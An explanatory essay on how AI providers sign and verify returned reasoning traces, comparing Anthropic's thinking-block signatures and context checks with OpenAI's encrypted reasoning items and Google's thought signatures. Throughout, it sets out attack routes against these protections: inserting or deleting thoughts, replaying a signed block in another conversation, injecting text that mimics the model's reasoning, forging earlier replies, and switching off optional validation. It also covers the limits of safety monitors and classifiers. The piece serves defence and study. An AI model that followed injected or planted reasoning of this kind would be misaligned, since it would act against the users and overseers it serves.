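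Suppose the email assistant pauses while its software fetches a file, and an intruder in that software adds the thought that the assistant may forward the price list. If the thought matches Claude's style perfectly, no detector that reads only the text could tell who wrote it. A valid tag shows that the text came from the server, because only the server could have produced the tag. The check doesn't depend on the thought's harmfulness, style or persuasiveness.

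The intruder can do as much damage by deleting a thought as by adding one, for example by removing the passage where the assistant notes that the price list is confidential. Anthropic therefore requires the consecutive thinking blocks in the latest reply to match what the model generated, with none edited, reordered or selectively dropped.

The calculation should include the context $c$ because a thought Claude wrote in one conversation can be false in another. Suppose the user approved sending the price list to a distributor last week, and the assistant's trace recorded the approval. If the tag covered only $s$, an intruder could copy that block into today's conversation with the supplier and the tag would still be valid. With $c$ included, the tag no longer matches, because the messages before the block are different.

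### Checking the conversation before the reasoning

Anthropic introduced a context check with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. The API now verifies that a returned thinking block comes with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the request fails, or goes ahead without the block if the developer prefers. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* adds that a model can read blocks from only some other models, and that blocks from several recent models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one.

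Anthropic's support article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, gives the reason as illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs without authorisation. A user who changed the earlier messages could trick Claude into revealing the reasoning that Anthropic had encrypted. Anthropic describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts and warns that the copied models can gain dangerous capabilities without the safeguards that limit misuse. The account rule is also meant to protect private information in the reasoning if a transcript leaks.

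These attackers want to read genuine reasoning, not plant false reasoning as a hijacker does. The check would stop the copied approval in the email example, but Anthropic planned its rollout around distillation, starting with new accounts, where it sees the most distillation-related abuse. The check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it still exempts accounts created before August 31, 2026. An intruder in an established company's email software would probably be using one of those older accounts. On those four models, the basic signature would still stop a made-up thought, but the context check would not run.

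The context check also produces a kind of false alarm. Many agents rewrite their history for legitimate reasons, such as summarising old messages or changing the available tools, and those edits now cause errors. Anthropic has built other ways to make the common changes. These false alarms are much easier to manage than a probe's, because the same edit always triggers them, so a developer can fix the code once.

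Keeping the conversation on the server avoids the problem of edited history. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2, 2026 announce message threads, a beta feature in which the customer's software sends only new messages. Anthropic says the feature is meant to make requests smaller and responses faster, but it also leaves an intruder less history to edit. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, so an assistant that waits an hour for a reply would need another way to restore the conversation.

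### What OpenAI and Google protect

OpenAI already stored reasoning on its servers in 2025. Its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) explains that the customer's software receives an ID for each piece of reasoning and refers to it in later requests. For organisations that can't let OpenAI keep their data, the company offers encrypted reasoning items instead. The server decrypts a returned item in memory, uses it for the next response and then discards it. OpenAI aims here to meet data-retention rules and to let the model continue its earlier reasoning, which improved results on a coding benchmark by about 3%.

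A fault in LiteLLM's software, which distributes requests among model providers and accounts, revealed that OpenAI also verifies these items. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes requests that failed because the software had sent an encrypted item to a different account from the one that created it. OpenAI responded with an error message that it could not verify the content, and pointed to the organisation's ID. This is good evidence that OpenAI checks where an item came from, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI also checks the surrounding conversation. OpenAI's rule on changing the context is looser than Anthropic's. Its guide for GPT-5.5, *Reasoning models*, allows developers to shorten parts of the context as long as they leave everything between the last user message and the tool's output untouched.

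Google's equivalent is the thought signature, an encrypted representation of the model's reasoning. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares it to a "save state" that lets the model resume after a tool returns its result. With Gemini 3 models, the API rejects a request if the first tool call in any step of the current turn lacks its signature. According to Google's *Thought Signatures*, the API doesn't validate earlier turns, and a missing signature on ordinary text causes no error.

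Google also documents a way to skip validation for tool calls that Gemini did not generate, such as those in a conversation transferred from another model. It strongly discourages this, partly because it makes the model perform worse. That wouldn't deter an intruder, so a check that the caller can switch off gives little protection against someone who controls the calling software.

| Provider | What the customer's software sends back | What the interface checks | Stated purpose |
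|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thinking block with an encrypted signature | That Claude generated the block and, for many accounts, that the context is unchanged | Continuity, privacy, preventing distillation |
| OpenAI | An ID or an encrypted reasoning item | At least which organisation the encrypted item belongs to | Continuity, data-retention rules |
| Google | Encrypted thought signature | Signatures on tool calls in the current turn, unless the caller opts out | Continuity, better tool use |

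### Genuine reasoning that an attacker steered

A signature doesn't show whether reasoning is sound. If the supplier's message contains text that imitates Claude's thinking, and Claude then concludes that it may send the price list, Claude has written that conclusion itself, so the thinking block will pass every check. The block will also pass if a prompt steers the model into bad reasoning, such as the long puzzles that Zhao and colleagues used. People who can't edit the model's turn can still use both methods, so interface checks don't stop the attacks that outsiders can most easily attempt.

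Anthropic advises developers to pass untrusted files to Claude only as tool results. If developers delete injected text from a conversation, it advises them to also delete every thinking block after the first place the text appears. Those blocks would fail the context check anyway once the injected text was gone, but deleting them also lets Claude continue without any reasoning that the text might have influenced. Someone has to find the injected text first, though, and a signature doesn't help with that.

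Ordinary replies have less protection than reasoning. Claude's ban on prefill applies only to the final turn of a request, so the customer's software can still supply earlier replies. Anthropic's guide explains how to include a reply that another company's model wrote. An intruder could therefore put the false permission into an earlier reply. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 rarely noticed tampering in earlier replies.

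Watermarking might eventually help. Anthropic watermarks text generated by Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so in principle it could test whether Claude wrote an earlier reply, but a one-sentence permission is probably too short for a reliable test.

None of this restrains people who run open-weight models on their own hardware, since they control the server, the key and the check. OpenAI treats such models differently. Its API specification, as quoted in the developer forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, includes a field for clear-text reasoning from gpt-oss, the company's open-weight family. Signing could still help an honest operator protect a model from an intruder elsewhere in the same system, but it can't protect the public from an operator who wants harmful answers, which is the situation Struppek and colleagues tested.

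### What providers disclose about tests and monitors

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a published report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic says the model improved on most alignment measures but was slightly more susceptible to prefill than Sonnet 4.6. Customers can't prefill either model, so Anthropic must have run this test with access that customers lack. The result illustrates that blocking an attack at the interface doesn't make the model more resistant to it. It is weaker evidence about hijacked traces, because "prefill" could refer to the opening of an answer, an earlier reply or the reasoning.

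Other headline results are too broad to help. Anthropic rates the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as very low, and its launch announcement reports that Mythos 5 shows little misaligned behavior, a category that includes cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. A model can have a low average rate of misbehavior across many kinds and still fail often on one unusual kind, such as accepting an inserted permission.

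The providers' guides to reasoning describe no feature that has a model judge its own unfinished trace. The closest feature is probably the redacted thinking block, which Anthropic may return when it has hidden part of Claude's reasoning for safety. Some component must have flagged that passage, but the guide doesn't identify the component or specify when it runs. Redaction also doesn't stop or correct the model. The block still contains the passage in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends the block back to Claude with the next request.

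Anthropic's systems can also refuse a request and pass it to a fallback model, which can't read the refusing model's reasoning. This resembles a restart that discards the trace and changes the model, although the prompt that caused the refusal remains. In its thinking guide, Anthropic attributes at least some of these refusals to a classifier. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, it also mentions improving the classifiers that block risky cybersecurity exchanges. A classifier could be a separate model or a probe on Claude's hidden states, so we can't tell from the term alone whether any self-monitoring is involved.

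Public documentation is most reliable on what the interface accepts, because users can test it. Any customer can send a prefilled request and see the error, and LiteLLM's developers ran into OpenAI's verification by accident. However, the rules can change quickly, as the removal of prefill showed.

Customers can't inspect the safeguards behind the interface in the same way. They usually see only an answer or a refusal, and a refusal could come from the model's training, a check on its reasoning or a filter on the prompt. Providers also have good reason not to describe their monitors, since details would help attackers avoid them. A provider's silence is therefore weak evidence that it runs no self-checks. Mentioning classifiers also does little to show that they would catch a hijacked trace. A provider could publish more useful evidence without revealing how its monitor works. It could insert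 reasoning of several lengths into its own model and report how often the model recovers with the monitor on and off, along with the false-alarm rate on untouched traces.
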